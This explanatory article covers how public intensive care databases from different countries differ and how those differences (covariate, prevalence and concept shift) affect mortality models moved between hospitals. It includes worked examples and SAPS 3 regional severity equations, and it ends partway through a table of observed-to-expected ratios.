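# Differences between intensive care data from different regions, and their effect on models moved from one hospital to another

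## Intensive care databases and what it means for their data to differ

An intensive care unit (ICU) is a hospital ward for patients who need continuous monitoring or organ support, such as a ventilator or drugs that hold up blood pressure. Monitors, laboratories and nurses record every stay in detail. Several hospitals in the United States, Europe and Asia have removed patients' identities from these records and opened them to outside researchers, who use them to study treatments and to train models that estimate a patient's risk of death or organ failure.

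A model usually does best at the hospital whose patients it was trained on. Hospitals differ in whom they admit, what they measure and how they treat, and a model can learn a hospital's practices along with facts about illness. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *Generalisability of deep learning-based early warning in the intensive care unit*, give the example of a hospital whose protocol for suspected sepsis (organ failure triggered by infection) prescribes a fixed set of tests. A model trained there may learn to treat the presence of those tests as a sign of sepsis, and it will then do worse where doctors follow another protocol. Researchers call a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on a *distribution shift*.

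Most public hospital databases come from intensive care. According to *Overview of public healthcare databases* (Delange, 2026), this is because an ICU records vital signs, ventilation and drugs in a single software system, whereas ordinary ward records are sparser and spread across several.

### What an ICU records

*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger et al., 2026) sorts the variables into five groups. Demographics (age, sex, height, weight) are treated as constant during a stay. Vital signs, such as heart rate, blood pressure and temperature, come from continuous monitoring. Laboratory tests measure substances in the blood. Two that recur in this field are lactate, which tends to rise when tissues run short of oxygen, and creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail. Treatments include drugs, fluids and ventilation. Administrative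 variables are the type of admission, the year and the ward. A patient's measurements and treatments, each with its time, make up a *clinical time series*.

These streams are recorded at very different rates, which also depend on the hospital. Bennett, Plečko and colleagues (2023), in *ricu*, found a median of one stored heart rate per hour in a Boston database, 30 in one from Bern and 60 in one from Amsterdam. Lactate was recorded about four to seven times a day and bilirubin, a marker of liver function, about once.

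### From the record to hourly rows

Many models cannot take such uneven input directly, so researchers turn each stay into a table with one row per hour, counted from admission. They combine several readings of a variable in the same hour into one number, often the median. They fill an hour that has no reading with the most recent earlier value, a rule known as *last observation carried forward*. For hours before the first reading, Rockenschaub and colleagues use the average over the training patients. They also add a 0 or 1 flag for each variable to show whether its value is a real reading or a filled gap.

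In this example, the patient is invented, the average lactate among the training patients is 2.0, and a flag of 1 marks a filled-in cell.

| Hour | Heart rates stored | Heart rate in row | Flag | Lactate stored | Lactate in row | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96, 98, 104 | 98 | 0 | none | 2.0 | 1 |
| 1 | 102 | 102 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 2 | none | 102 | 1 | none | 2.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 110, 118 | 114 | 0 | none | 2.8 | 1 |
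| 4 | 121 | 121 | 0 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0 |

In hour 3 the model receives a lactate value that is two hours old. The true value has probably begun to climb by then, and only the heart rate suggests this. The flags are also informative, because a doctor who orders a lactate test often suspects something. They are less informative on wards where nurses draw lactate on a fixed schedule, because a new value there has little to do with suspicion.

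Drugs need a different rule. *Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (Burger, Sergeev and colleagues, 2024) never carries a treatment forward, so an empty cell in a drug column means the patient received none of that drug. It uses five-minute rows for three databases with frequent readings and hourly rows for the rest. It also offers a format without filling, in which each actual measurement becomes a triplet of time, variable and value.

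Researchers exclude some stays before any of this. Rockenschaub and colleagues leave out stays under six hours and stays with a gap of more than 12 hours without a measurement. Burger and colleagues keep stays as short as four hours and allow gaps of up to 48 hours. These choices change which patients a database seems to contain. In the Amsterdam data, one of them alters the death rate by half, as the worked example below shows.

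### The open databases

Nine databases recur in this literature. The counts and average stays below are those of Londschien and colleagues, after their own processing.

| Database | Source | Country | Years | ICU stays | Average stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III (older part) | one Boston hospital | USA | 2001–2008 | 34,154 | 4.3 days |
| MIMIC-IV | the same hospital | USA | 2008–2022 | 93,679 | 3.3 days |
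| eICU | about 200 hospitals | USA | 2014–2015 | 188,257 | 2.7 days |
| NWICU | 12 hospitals around Chicago | USA | 2020–2022 | 28,150 | 3.2 days |
| HiRID | Bern | Switzerland | 2008–2016 | 33,586 | 2.2 days |
| AmsterdamUMCdb | Amsterdam | Netherlands | 2003–2016 | 22,897 | 3.3 days |
| SICdb | Salzburg | Austria | 2013–2021 | 27,115 | 3.0 days |
| PICdb | children's hospital, Zhejiang | China | 2010–2018 | 13,516 | 5.2 days |
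| Zigong | one hospital, patients with suspected infection | China | 2019–2020 | 2,583 | 6.5 days |

The Boston hospital changed its ICU software in 2008, and Londschien and colleagues keep only the part of MIMIC-III from before the change, so that no patient appears in both MIMIC rows of the table. The full MIMIC-III has 61,532 stays and runs to 2012. The table dates eICU to 2014–2015, following Bennett and colleagues, while Londschien and colleagues give 2015–2016. All the eICU hospitals took part in a Philips telehealth programme, described in *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018).

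The average stay is 3.3 days in both Amsterdam and MIMIC-IV, but Bennett and colleagues report a median of 1.1 days for Amsterdam and 1.9 for MIMIC-IV. Half of Amsterdam's patients leave within about a day, and a minority with very long stays pull the average up.

The nine databases contain about 444,000 stays. Just over three quarters are American, 19% come from three European hospitals and under 4% come from China. Neither Chinese database represents Chinese intensive care well, since one holds mostly infants (the mean age is 0.8 years) and the other only patients with a suspected infection. If a model trained in Boston fails on either, the difference in patients could be a reason, as well as geography.

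Access to the open databases is also restricted. Most of the nine are on PhysioNet, a platform that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology run, and users must complete a course in research ethics and sign a data use agreement. PhysioNet's *Latest News* (2026) reports that since July 2025 the platform has blocked users in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba, North Korea and Venezuela from some of its controlled datasets, to comply with a US rule on sensitive personal data.

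Large parts of the world are missing from the table. Low- and middle-income countries hold 80% of the world's people, according to *Implementing an ICU registry in Ethiopia*, but China is the only one of them with a row. No African hospital appears in Delange's overview or in Burger and colleagues' collection. Many wards in low- and middle-income countries do report to registries, which cover more than 3,000 ICUs in over 30 countries, according to *Towards a common core dataset for critical care*. But a registry typically stores a patient's diagnosis, severity and outcome, which is far less than a model that works hour by hour needs.

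Newer releases fill a few of the gaps. Steil, Brandão Lima Vanhoz and colleagues (2026) released records of 30,599 adults from a Brazilian hospital, all with at least one ICU admission, in *Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care Brazil (MIMIC-BR)*. The contributors must approve each study. The table of deaths has only 46 entries, which would be a death rate of 0.15%. That is implausibly low for such patients, so the data cannot yet be used to model mortality. *Generalizing intensive care AI across time scales in resource-limited settings* (2026) reports that India's SafeICU database is available to credentialed users. Burger and colleagues left out a Russian dataset because access requires a contract and payment.

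### Harmonisation

Two hospitals can measure the same thing but store it so differently that a program written for one hospital's data cannot read the other's. MIMIC-III stores its records in 26 tables, and HiRID uses five. MIMIC-III and HiRID give each reading a calendar time, randomly shifted for privacy, while eICU and AmsterdamUMCdb give the time since admission. *Harmonisation* means converting several databases to the same variables, units, time steps and outcome definitions.

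The common tool for this is ricu, a package for the statistical language R by Bennett and colleagues. It defines each clinical quantity as a *concept*, with instructions for finding it in each database. For heart rate in MIMIC-III, the instructions give the table to search and two item codes, 211 and 220045, one for each generation of the hospital's software. They also give the accepted units and a range of 0 to 300, and ricu discards values outside that range. A user who requests heart rate gets the same kind of table from any supported database. The 2023 version has 119 concepts for five databases, though no database covers them all. Some concepts are calculated from others, such as an organ failure score that uses blood pressure, creatinine and other measurements.

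Small settings in such a recipe can affect the resulting data. By default, ricu takes the median when several values share a time step. This is sensible for heart rate but wrong for insulin, because a patient given three doses in an hour has received their sum. Bennett and colleagues warn that the median would understate the total dose.

Burger and colleagues extended ricu to more databases, including Salzburg and the two Chinese ones, and to treatments. Treatments take more work because every hospital has its own list of drug names. Their "antibiotics" concept combines 1,173 entries, 330 of them from eICU. Another approach is to agree on a format first and have hospitals convert their own records to it. *A Common Longitudinal Intensive Care Unit Data Format (CLIF)* describes doing this for 111,440 admissions at 39 hospitals.

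Even careful harmonisation cannot remove every difference between databases. Londschien and colleagues define circulatory failure as low blood pressure (or treatment for it) together with high lactate, and they normally call a patient stable only when both measurements exist and are normal. PICdb and Zigong contain so few readings of mean arterial pressure that this rule would have left almost no stable patients. For those two databases, the researchers therefore allow a patient to be called stable when the blood pressure reading is missing. This is reasonable, but the label means something slightly different in the two Chinese databases than in the data from Bern. Definitions of sepsis vary even more, with published estimates of its frequency in MIMIC-III alone ranging from 11.3% to 49.1%.

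### Three kinds of shift

Suppose the conversion has gone well and a heart rate is a heart rate everywhere. The patients, the doctors and the death rates still differ. To say precisely how, write *x* for everything a model receives about a patient and *y* for the outcome, with *y* = 1 for death and *y* = 0 for survival. A hospital's data follow a joint distribution P(x, y), the probability of meeting a patient with these inputs and this outcome. It splits in two ways:

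P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

In the first product, P(x) is the mix of patients and P(y | x) is the risk of death for a patient with inputs x, which a model tries to estimate. In the second, P(y) is the overall death rate and P(x | y) is the distribution of inputs among patients who die and among those who survive.

**Covariate shift** means that P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. For example, one unit may admit older patients than another, while an 80-year-old with a given set of readings faces the same risk in both. A model that estimates these risks correctly needs no correction, but its estimates may be wrong for kinds of patients that were rare in its training data.

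**Prevalence shift**, which many papers call label shift, means that P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. For example, deaths are more common at one site, but the patients who die have the same mix of characteristics at both sites, and so do the survivors.

**Concept shift** means that P(y | x) itself changes, so that the same inputs carry a different risk. Treatment policy is a likely cause. Londschien and colleagues point out that drugs which raise blood pressure do so everywhere, whereas the link between receiving them and dying arises because doctors give them to the very ill. That link weakens in a hospital that gives them to most patients. (Strictly, a prevalence shift changes P(y | x) too, but it multiplies everybody's odds by one common factor. The name concept shift is most useful for changes that no such factor can undo.)

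One unit can have a higher death rate than another because it admits sicker patients, which is covariate shift, or because identical patients are more likely to die there, which is concept shift. Death rates alone are not enough to distinguish the two, and pairs of hospitals usually differ in both ways.

### Measures of a model's performance

The standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk is the **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so doubling every predicted risk does not change it.

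The **AUPRC**, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises the trade-off between recall and precision over all alarm thresholds. Recall is the share of deaths that the model flags in advance, and precision is the share of flagged patients who die. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. The baseline AUPRC is the death rate, because a model that flags patients at random has a precision equal to that rate.

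Differences in mortality make the AUPRC hard to compare between hospitals. Suppose that, at a given threshold, a model catches 80% of deaths and wrongly flags 20% of survivors. Where 158 of 1,000 patients die, it raises about 126 correct alarms and 168 false ones, a precision of 43%. Where 55 of 1,000 die, it raises 44 correct alarms and 189 false ones, so its precision drops to 19% even though its AUROC is unchanged.

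**Calibration** is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk of death will die. A model can rank patients perfectly by risk and still be badly calibrated, which matters when doctors use the predicted risk to make decisions.

*External validation* tests a model on patients from a site that supplied no training data. A fall in AUROC there does not prove that the model is flawed. If the new unit's patients are all similarly ill, even a model that predicts every risk exactly will rank them poorly. A fairer comparison is with a *local model*, trained on the target hospital's own patients.

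### Correcting for a different death rate

A pure prevalence shift has an exact remedy. By Bayes' rule, a patient's odds of dying are the product of a term for the evidence and the base odds of the hospital, where π is the hospital's death rate:

P(y = 1 | x) / P(y = 0 | x) = [P(x | y = 1) / P(x | y = 0)] · [π / (1 − π)]

Under prevalence shift, the evidence term is the same at both sites, so adapting a prediction to the new site only requires dividing its odds by the old base odds and multiplying by the new ones.

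In the mortality study by Rockenschaub and colleagues, 15.8% of stays in the Amsterdam data and 5.5% of those in eICU ended in death in the ICU. The base odds of death are 0.158 / 0.842 = 0.188 in Amsterdam and 0.055 / 0.945 = 0.058 in eICU, a ratio of 0.31. Suppose a model from Amsterdam gives a patient a 30% risk, or odds of 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43. Multiplying these odds by 0.31 to adjust for eICU's lower death rate gives 0.13, a risk of about 12%. A prediction of 60% becomes 32%, and one of 5% becomes 1.6%. Every prediction falls, but their order doesn't change, so the AUROC stays the same.

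The base rates must describe the same kind of patients as the predictions. Rockenschaub and colleagues predicted death after 24 hours in the unit and counted only stays of at least 30 hours, which excludes the many Amsterdam patients who go home or to a ward within a day. *Systematic Review and Comparison of Publicly Available ICU Data Sets* (Sauer, Dam and colleagues, 2022) reports ICU death rates over all admissions, which are 9.9% in Amsterdam and still 5.5% in eICU. Using those rates would change the 30% to 18.5%, which is wrong for this model.

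The model must also be well calibrated on its original database, and the two databases must differ only in how common death is, not in what survivors or patients who die are like. The second condition looks doubtful here. Sauer and colleagues report that 83% of Amsterdam's patients were ventilated, compared with 21% of eICU's. Even if every patient who died in Amsterdam was ventilated, at least 81% of the survivors must have been too, whereas at most 22% of eICU's survivors could have been. Gaps in eICU's records may exaggerate this difference, but it seems too large for survivors to be alike in both databases.

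If Amsterdam's patients were sicker, but patients with the same readings ran the same risk in both places, the 30% estimate would already be correct and the correction would make it worse. Local outcomes can distinguish these cases. Among 200 eICU patients whose risk the Amsterdam model puts at 30%, about 24 would die under a pure prevalence shift and about 60 under a pure covariate shift.

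## Patients and laboratory values in five databases from four countries

Death rates don't explain why two hospitals differ, so researchers have also compared the patients and their blood tests directly. *Varying association of laboratory values with reference ranges and outcomes* (Xu, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2021) compares 259,382 people in five databases. Three of these are MIMIC-III, eICU and AmsterdamUMCdb. The other two cover nine ICUs at a military hospital in Beijing and a university hospital in Tarragona, Spain. Both hospitals share their records only on request.

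The study began with a question about laboratory reference ranges, the "normal" limits printed beside each result. These ranges usually come from healthy outpatients and fit critically ill patients badly. In all five databases, most patients had haemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen in the blood) below the local range, even among those with the best outcomes. For anyone moving a model to another hospital, the more useful finding is how much the link between a test result and the outcome changes between hospitals.

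Xu and colleagues took each adult's first ICU admission and recorded the highest creatinine, lactate and sodium and the lowest haemoglobin from the first 24 hours. They compared a best-outcome group, who survived and whose stays were in the shortest quarter, with a worst-outcome group, who died in the ICU. Most patients belong to neither group. *Assessment of Intensive Care Unit Laboratory Values That Differ From Reference Ranges* (Tyler, Du and colleagues, 2018) used the same design on 38,605 patients, of whom 23% fell into the best group and 8% into the worst. Because the design compares extremes, a test that separates these groups well will do worse on a whole ward.

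| | MIMIC-III | eICU | Beijing | Amsterdam | Tarragona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 38,508 | 132,994 | 63,515 | 20,127 | 4,238 |
| Years | 2001–2012 | 2014–2015 | 2008–2019 | 2003–2016 | 2015–2019 |
| Median age | 66 | 65 | 57 | age bands only | 63 |
| Planned admission | 15.8% | 18.5% | 46.3% | 71.7% | 4.2% |
| After cardiac surgery | 19.8% | 9.1% | 11.4% | 35.0% | 0% |
| Received ventilation | 49.8% | 37.0% | not recorded | 69.8% | 43.5% |
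| Median ICU stay | 50 hours | 39 hours | 95 hours | 25 hours | 94 hours |
| Died in the ICU | 7.66% | 5.73% | 5.89% | 9.58% | 14.61% |

Planned heart surgery can explain both Amsterdam's short stays and its frequent ventilation, since patients typically spend some hours on a ventilator afterwards and leave the next day. Tarragona took in nobody after heart surgery and had the highest death rate, but this does not show that its emergency patients were the sickest. If 2% of Amsterdam's planned patients died, then about 1,640 of its 1,929 deaths were among its 5,698 emergency patients, a rate of 29%, compared with about 15% in Tarragona. The two emergency rates would match only if about 7% of Amsterdam's planned patients died, which seems high for scheduled operations.

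The difference in ventilation between Amsterdam and eICU is smaller here than in Sauer and colleagues' figures, probably because the two teams selected patients and defined ventilation differently. It is still large enough that survivors in the two databases differ.

### One blood test at five sites

Xu and colleagues used two measures to compare the groups. The *overlapping coefficient* is the area that two distributions share. Draw one curve for the creatinine values of the best-outcome patients and another for the worst-outcome patients, each with an area of 1 beneath it. Calling the curves f and g,

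overlap = ∫ min(f(x), g(x)) dx

The result is 1 if the curves coincide and 0 if they have no values in common. If low, medium and high readings made up 70%, 20% and 10% of one group and 30%, 30% and 40% of the other, the overlap would be 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6. Half the overlap is how often the best possible guess of a patient's group from this one reading would be wrong, if both groups are equally likely. In this example, that is 30% of the time.

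The *standardised mean difference* is the best group's average minus the worst group's average, divided by the standard deviation within the groups. It is negative for creatinine because patients who die tend to have higher values. Xu and colleagues call a difference below 0.2 small and one above 0.8 large, regardless of sign. The table gives the overlap, with the standardised mean difference in brackets.

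| Test | MIMIC-III | eICU | Beijing | Amsterdam | Tarragona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 0.65 (−0.53) | 0.62 (−0.48) | 0.48 (−0.92) | 0.61 (−0.48) | 0.67 (−0.46) |
| Haemoglobin | 0.85 (0.35) | 0.74 (0.61) | 0.67 (0.80) | 0.81 (0.42) | 0.86 (0.32) |
| Lactate | 0.65 (−0.65) | 0.57 (−1.03) | not recorded | 0.47 (−1.01) | 0.57 (−0.73) |
| Sodium | 0.76 (−0.31) | 0.77 (−0.35) | 0.75 (−0.09) | 0.67 (−0.74) | 0.75 (−0.31) |

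A guess from creatinine alone would be wrong about 24% of the time in Beijing and 34% in Tarragona. Lactate separates the groups best on average, with a mean overlap of 0.57 over the four databases that record it. (The published mean of 0.45 counts Beijing's missing figure as zero.)

If both Beijing groups followed bell curves of equal width, a difference of 0.92 would give an overlap of about 0.65. The actual overlap is 0.48, so the curves must also differ in shape. The middle 95% of Beijing's best-outcome patients had a peak creatinine between 0.44 and 1.51 mg/dL, while at the other four sites the upper end for this group lay between 4.5 and 6.45. Patients who died in Beijing had values much like those of patients who died elsewhere, with an upper end of 7.49. Creatinine separates the two groups well in Beijing because hardly anyone with a high value leaves quickly and alive. At the other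 sites some do, possibly including patients with long-standing kidney disease, whose usual creatinine is high.

Xu and colleagues suggest that Beijing's younger patients partly explain its lower creatinine. They think fluid treatment is an unlikely cause because it was similar elsewhere. Dialysis also lowers creatinine, but they could not check its effect because Beijing's records do not cover it. Planned admissions may also contribute, because surgeons tend to choose patients whose kidneys work. But planned admissions made up a much larger share in Amsterdam than in Beijing, and Amsterdam's overlap for creatinine was 0.61.

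If the sites differed only in their death rates (a pure prevalence shift), these overlaps would be the same everywhere, because patients who die would look alike at every site and so would survivors. "Best outcome" does not mean the same thing at each site, since the shortest quarter of stays ends at 20 hours in Amsterdam and at 46 in Beijing. That could account for some of the differences in the table, but not for the one between Beijing and Tarragona, because Tarragona's cutoff of 48 hours is close to Beijing's. Correcting a Beijing model only for Tarragona's death rate would therefore not be enough.

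Xu and colleagues did not adjust for age, diagnosis or type of admission, so the same patient might run the same risk in both cities. A model that receives all three might transfer better than creatinine alone.

### Beds and the threshold for admission

A country with few ICU beds has to keep them for the sickest patients, which changes who appears in its data. *Variation in critical care services across North America and Western Europe* (2008) compares eight countries using figures from around 2005. Britain had 3.3 adult ICU beds per 100,000 people and Germany had 24.0, and yearly admissions ranged from 216 to 2,353 per 100,000. Countries with more beds had lower hospital mortality among ICU patients (a correlation of −0.82). More beds may save lives, but they also allow hospitals to admit patients who are unlikely to die, which by itself lowers the death rate.

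Individual records from two of these countries support the second explanation. *Comparison of medical admissions to intensive care units* (Wunsch, Angus and colleagues, 2011) covers 172,785 non-surgical admissions from 2002 to 2004, when the United States had seven times as many ICU beds per head as the United Kingdom.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Came straight from the emergency room | 58.0% | 33.4% |
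| Mean days in hospital before the ICU | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Aged 85 or over | 7.8% | 3.2% |
| Ventilated within 24 hours | 27.4% | 68.0% |
| Mean Acute Physiology Score (higher is sicker) | 10.6 | 16.7 |
| Died in hospital | 15.9% | 38.0% |

The raw odds of death were about 3.2 times as high in Britain. Adjusting for severity and other recorded differences brought the ratio down to 1.73. Taken at face value, that remainder is a concept shift, with the same recorded inputs and a higher risk. But when Wunsch and colleagues looked only at patients who came from the emergency room and needed a ventilator, the ratio was 1.09, with a confidence interval of 0.89 to 1.33. Once the comparison was between similar people, the difference mostly disappeared. Much of the 1.73 probably reflects differences between patients that the adjustment did not capture. (How deaths compare between regions at equal severity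 is the subject of the next section.)

This distinction matters less for a model than for a doctor, because a covariate shift in an unrecorded variable looks the same as a concept shift when only the recorded inputs are available. Beil, Moreno and colleagues (2024), in *Prognosticating the outcome of intensive care in older patients*, give an example from within eICU. They trained a model on younger patients to predict death from an organ failure score alone, then applied it to 5,252 patients aged 80 or over. The predictions were too low over part or all of the range, depending on how young the training patients were. The score left out age, so the same score carried a higher risk in the older group.

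American ICUs admit more dying patients than English ones, as well as milder cases. According to Columbia University Medical Center's *Study Compares Intensive Care Use In United States And England* (2009), half of all hospital deaths in the United States involve intensive care, compared with one in ten in England. Many people who would die in an American ICU die on an ordinary ward in England, so they never appear in English ICU data.

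The number of ICU beds per person still varied widely between countries in 2023. The OECD's *Hospital beds and occupancy* gives an average of 17 per 100,000 people across 31 mostly rich countries, with fewer than 5 in Sweden and New Zealand and around 40 or more in Czechia and Estonia. Most countries have more beds than before the pandemic. The comparison is rough because countries count beds differently. According to the notes in the OECD's *Intensive care unit (ICU) beds and use* (2025), the Czech total includes a lower level of care, in which a patient may need a ventilator for no more than a day, and Estonia cannot separate adult beds from those for children and newborns. Denmark reports no figure because it cannot tell which of its beds are ICU beds.

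Poorer countries fall far below this range. *A national survey of Intensive Care Medicine Services in Portugal* cites 0.1 adult intensive care beds per 100,000 people in Uganda and 0.8 in Bangladesh, compared with 27.0 in the United States.

Funding and policy affect which patients are in intensive care, as does the number of beds. *Frailty assessment in critically ill older adults* describes research in which European countries with social health insurance admitted a larger share of old and frail patients than countries that fund care through taxes. Japan is a rich country with only about five ICU beds per 100,000 people, and its ICU patients have a higher average severity score than American ones, according to *Mortality analysis among sepsis patients in and out of intensive care units*.

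However, national figures do not describe single hospitals. Tarragona's lack of heart surgery patients reflects one hospital, not Spain as a whole. MIMIC-III and eICU are both American, but MIMIC-III has twice eICU's share of heart surgery patients and a death rate a third higher.

### Where patients go next

These databases include only deaths that happen before the record ends. In the comparison by Wunsch and colleagues, the typical American patient spent 6 days in hospital and the typical British patient spent 10. Of those who left alive, 29% in the United States went to a skilled care facility, such as a nursing home, compared with 6% in Britain. In Medical Xpress' *Difference in ICU care between the US and UK* (2011), Wunsch explains that patients in these facilities die far more often than those who go home, and that American hospital records don't include those deaths.

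About 24% of all the American patients and about 4% of the British went to such a facility. If one in ten of them died within a month, counting those deaths would raise the American death rate from 15.9% to 18.3% and the British from 38.0% to 38.4%. Most of the gap would remain, but the missing deaths would affect a model trained on these records, which count those patients as survivors.

Xu and colleagues used death in the ICU as their outcome, which is even more sensitive to where patients go. They note that some of their best-outcome patients may have left the unit quickly to receive end-of-life care elsewhere.

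### Decisions to limit life support

Many ICU deaths follow a decision to stop treatment or not to add more, and these practices vary widely between regions. *Variations in end-of-life practices in intensive care units worldwide (Ethicus-2)* (2021) covers 87,951 admissions to 199 ICUs in 36 countries. Of the patients admitted, 12,850 died or had their treatment limited. Doctors withdrew life support from 53% of these 12,850 patients in Northern Europe, 13% in Africa and 6% in Latin America. The share who died after failed resuscitation was 4% in Northern Europe, 9% in North America, 23% in Southern Europe and 65% in Africa.

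*End-of-Life Practices in the Intensive Care Unit* summarises an earlier survey by the same network, which put the Netherlands in Northern Europe and Spain in Southern Europe. If Amsterdam and Tarragona follow the practices of their regions, patients in the two databases often die in different ways.

This can change the outcome that a model learns. Two patients on ventilators might have failing kidneys and identical readings on their third day. In one unit, the doctors and family agree to stop treatment, and the patient dies that afternoon. In the other, treatment continues for two more weeks, and the patient then dies or leaves the unit alive. A model that predicts death within 24 hours would need to give these patients different risks, but their vital signs and blood tests are the same. Some patients also survive after treatment is limited. In Ethicus-2, one in five patients with such a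 limit left hospital alive.

A flag for the decision would help, but Beil and colleagues list missing records of these decisions among the faults of training data. They also worry about a feedback effect, in which doctors in one place usually stop treating a certain kind of patient, those patients die, and a model trained on the records predicts death for the next one.

End-of-life practice and admission thresholds also tend to vary together, which makes their effects hard to separate. *Human Development Index and outcomes in older critically ill patients* (2026) compares older ICU patients in European countries above and below 0.90 on the index, a United Nations measure that combines income, schooling and life expectancy. Countries below 0.90 had a median of 4 ICU beds per 100,000 people, against 10 in the others. Their patients had more organ failure, and 81% were ventilated through a tube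 in the windpipe, compared with 51%. Yet doctors limited treatment for only 20% of them, against 39%. A model moved from the higher-index countries to the lower-index ones would be applied to patients who are sicker and whose treatment is limited less often.

Practice also changes over time within the same hospitals. Mentzelopoulos, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Derivation and performance of an end-of-life practice score*, compared 22 European ICUs in 1999–2000 and 2015–2016. Among patients who died or had a treatment limit, the odds of having treatment limited were about 36 times higher in the later period, after adjustment for age, diagnosis and the unit's own procedures. The confidence interval is very wide (9 to 144), but even its lower end is a large change. Units with written protocols for end-of-life care limited treatment more often, as did those that consulted palliative care specialists.

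AmsterdamUMCdb covers 2003 to 2016, almost exactly the years between the two surveys, while Tarragona's records begin only in 2015. Some of the apparent difference between the Netherlands and Spain in the data of Xu and colleagues may therefore be due to the different time periods.

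## The SAPS 3 severity score and its separate equations for each region

An intensive care unit may have a higher death rate because its patients are sicker. A *severity score* accounts for this by predicting each patient's chance of death from their condition at admission. Doctors give points for age, diagnosis and abnormal readings, and a formula converts the total into a probability. The sum of these probabilities across a unit's patients is its expected number of deaths. The *observed-to-expected ratio* is actual deaths divided by expected deaths, so a ratio of 1.2 means 20% more deaths than predicted.

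Older severity scores were developed on patients from Europe and North America and fitted patients elsewhere badly. In the first part of *SAPS 3*, Metnitz, Moreno and colleagues (2005) tested the 1993 Simplified Acute Physiology Score II (SAPS II) on patients from around the world. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths was 0.86 in Central and Western Europe and 1.32 in Central and South America. SAPS 3 was meant to replace SAPS II.

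### Building the score

In the autumn of 2002, 309 ICUs recorded 22,791 admissions over about two months. After removing repeat admissions, children and incomplete records, the researchers had 19,577 patients from 307 units in 35 countries. None of these countries was African, as van der Merwe, Kapp and colleagues (2020) point out in *The SAPS 3 score as a predictor of hospital mortality*.

The score predicts death before hospital discharge. The researchers excluded 2,793 patients who were still in hospital when the study ended or whose outcome was unknown, which left 16,784 patients from 303 units. The share who died in the ICU rose from 15.2% to 17.7%, so nearly all the excluded patients must have left the ICU alive. Many of them probably survived, and the score may therefore have slightly overestimated the risk of death from the start.

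Moreno, Metnitz and colleagues (2005) describe the model in the second half of the *SAPS 3* publication. They split the patients into five parts and selected predictors five times, leaving out a different part each time. Their rule was to keep only predictors selected all five times, but they made exceptions for some selected at least three times. The final model gave each ICU its own baseline death rate so that one unit's unusual results would not distort the points for a diagnosis.

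The final SAPS 3 score uses 20 variables. Five describe the patient before intensive care, such as age, chronic disease and days already spent in hospital, and account for half of the score's explanatory power. Five more describe the circumstances of admission and account for 22.5%. The other ten are physiological readings taken within an hour of admission, which account for 27.5%.

A hypothetical 72-year-old who arrives from the emergency room in septic shock (dangerously low blood pressure caused by infection) would have a SAPS 3 score of 60. Every patient starts with 16 points. This patient gets 13 more for age, 5 for coming from the emergency room, 3 for an unplanned admission, 5 for not having had surgery and 5 for septic shock. A systolic blood pressure of 72 adds 3, a pulse of 125 adds 5, mildly raised creatinine adds 2 and acidic blood adds 3. The average score in the study was 49.9,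 and scores ranged from 5 to 124.

This formula turns the score into a probability:

logit = −32.6659 + 7.3068 · ln(score + 20.5958)

probability of death = e^logit / (1 + e^logit)

The logit is the logarithm of the odds of dying. An ordinary logistic model would use the score itself, so every extra ten points would multiply the odds by the same amount. Moreno and colleagues instead used the logarithm of the shifted score to reduce the influence of extreme scores, and the shift of 20.5958 controls how much their influence shrinks. Going from 30 to 40 points multiplies the odds of death by 3.7, but going from 90 to 100 multiplies them by only 1.9.

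For a SAPS 3 score of 60, ln(60 + 20.5958) is 4.3894. Multiplying by 7.3068 and subtracting 32.6659 gives a logit of −0.593. The odds are then 0.553, which correspond to a probability of 35.6%.

### One score, several predictions

Moreno and colleagues then refitted the formula for each of seven world regions, keeping the points the same but letting the constant, slope and shift vary. They wanted hospitals to be able to choose between the global equation and a regional one. The global equation allows comparison with ICUs anywhere but may suit local conditions poorly. A regional equation compares a unit only with others in its region.

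The table puts three scores through the global equation and four of the regional ones, using the coefficients that Moreno and colleagues printed.

| Equation | Constant | Slope | Shift | Predicted deaths at 30 | At 60 | At 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | −32.6659 | 7.3068 | 20.5958 | 1.8% | 35.6% | 84.8% |
| Central and South America | −64.5990 | 13.2322 | 71.0599 | 2.9% | 47.9% | 93.4% |
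| Central and Western Europe | −36.0877 | 7.9867 | 22.2655 | 1.1% | 29.6% | 83.4% |
| Eastern Europe | −60.1771 | 12.6847 | 51.4043 | 1.2% | 40.3% | 93.3% |
| North America | −18.8839 | 4.3979 | 1 | 2.2% | 30.9% | 72.2% |

Among 100 patients with a score of 60, the South American equation predicts 48 deaths and the Western European one 30.

If regions differed only by a prevalence shift, each regional equation would multiply the global odds by the same factor at every score. The South American equation comes close to this for most patients, with a factor of 1.6 at a score of 30 and 1.7 at 60, but the factor rises to 2.5 at 90. The North American factor falls from 1.2 to 0.8 to 0.5 at the same scores, so that equation predicts more deaths than the global one among mild cases and fewer among severe ones. But only 797 patients came from North America, and few patients anywhere score near 90,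 so its factors at the lowest and highest scores are uncertain.

### Observed and expected deaths by region

The ratios below compare actual hospital deaths with the global equation's predictions. The patient counts and ICU death rates come from Metnitz and colleagues and include the patients with unknown hospital outcomes.

| Region | Patients | Died in the ICU | Observed-to-expected ratio (95% interval) |
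|---|---|---|---|
| Central and South America | 2,540 | 17.4% | 1.30 (1.23–1.37) |
| Eastern Europe | 1,084 | 16.9% | 1.09 (1.00–1.19) |
| Southern Europe and Mediterranean | 7,854 | 18.1% | 1.02 (0.98–1.05) |
| Northern Europe | 355 | 20.6% | 0.96 (0.83–1.09) |
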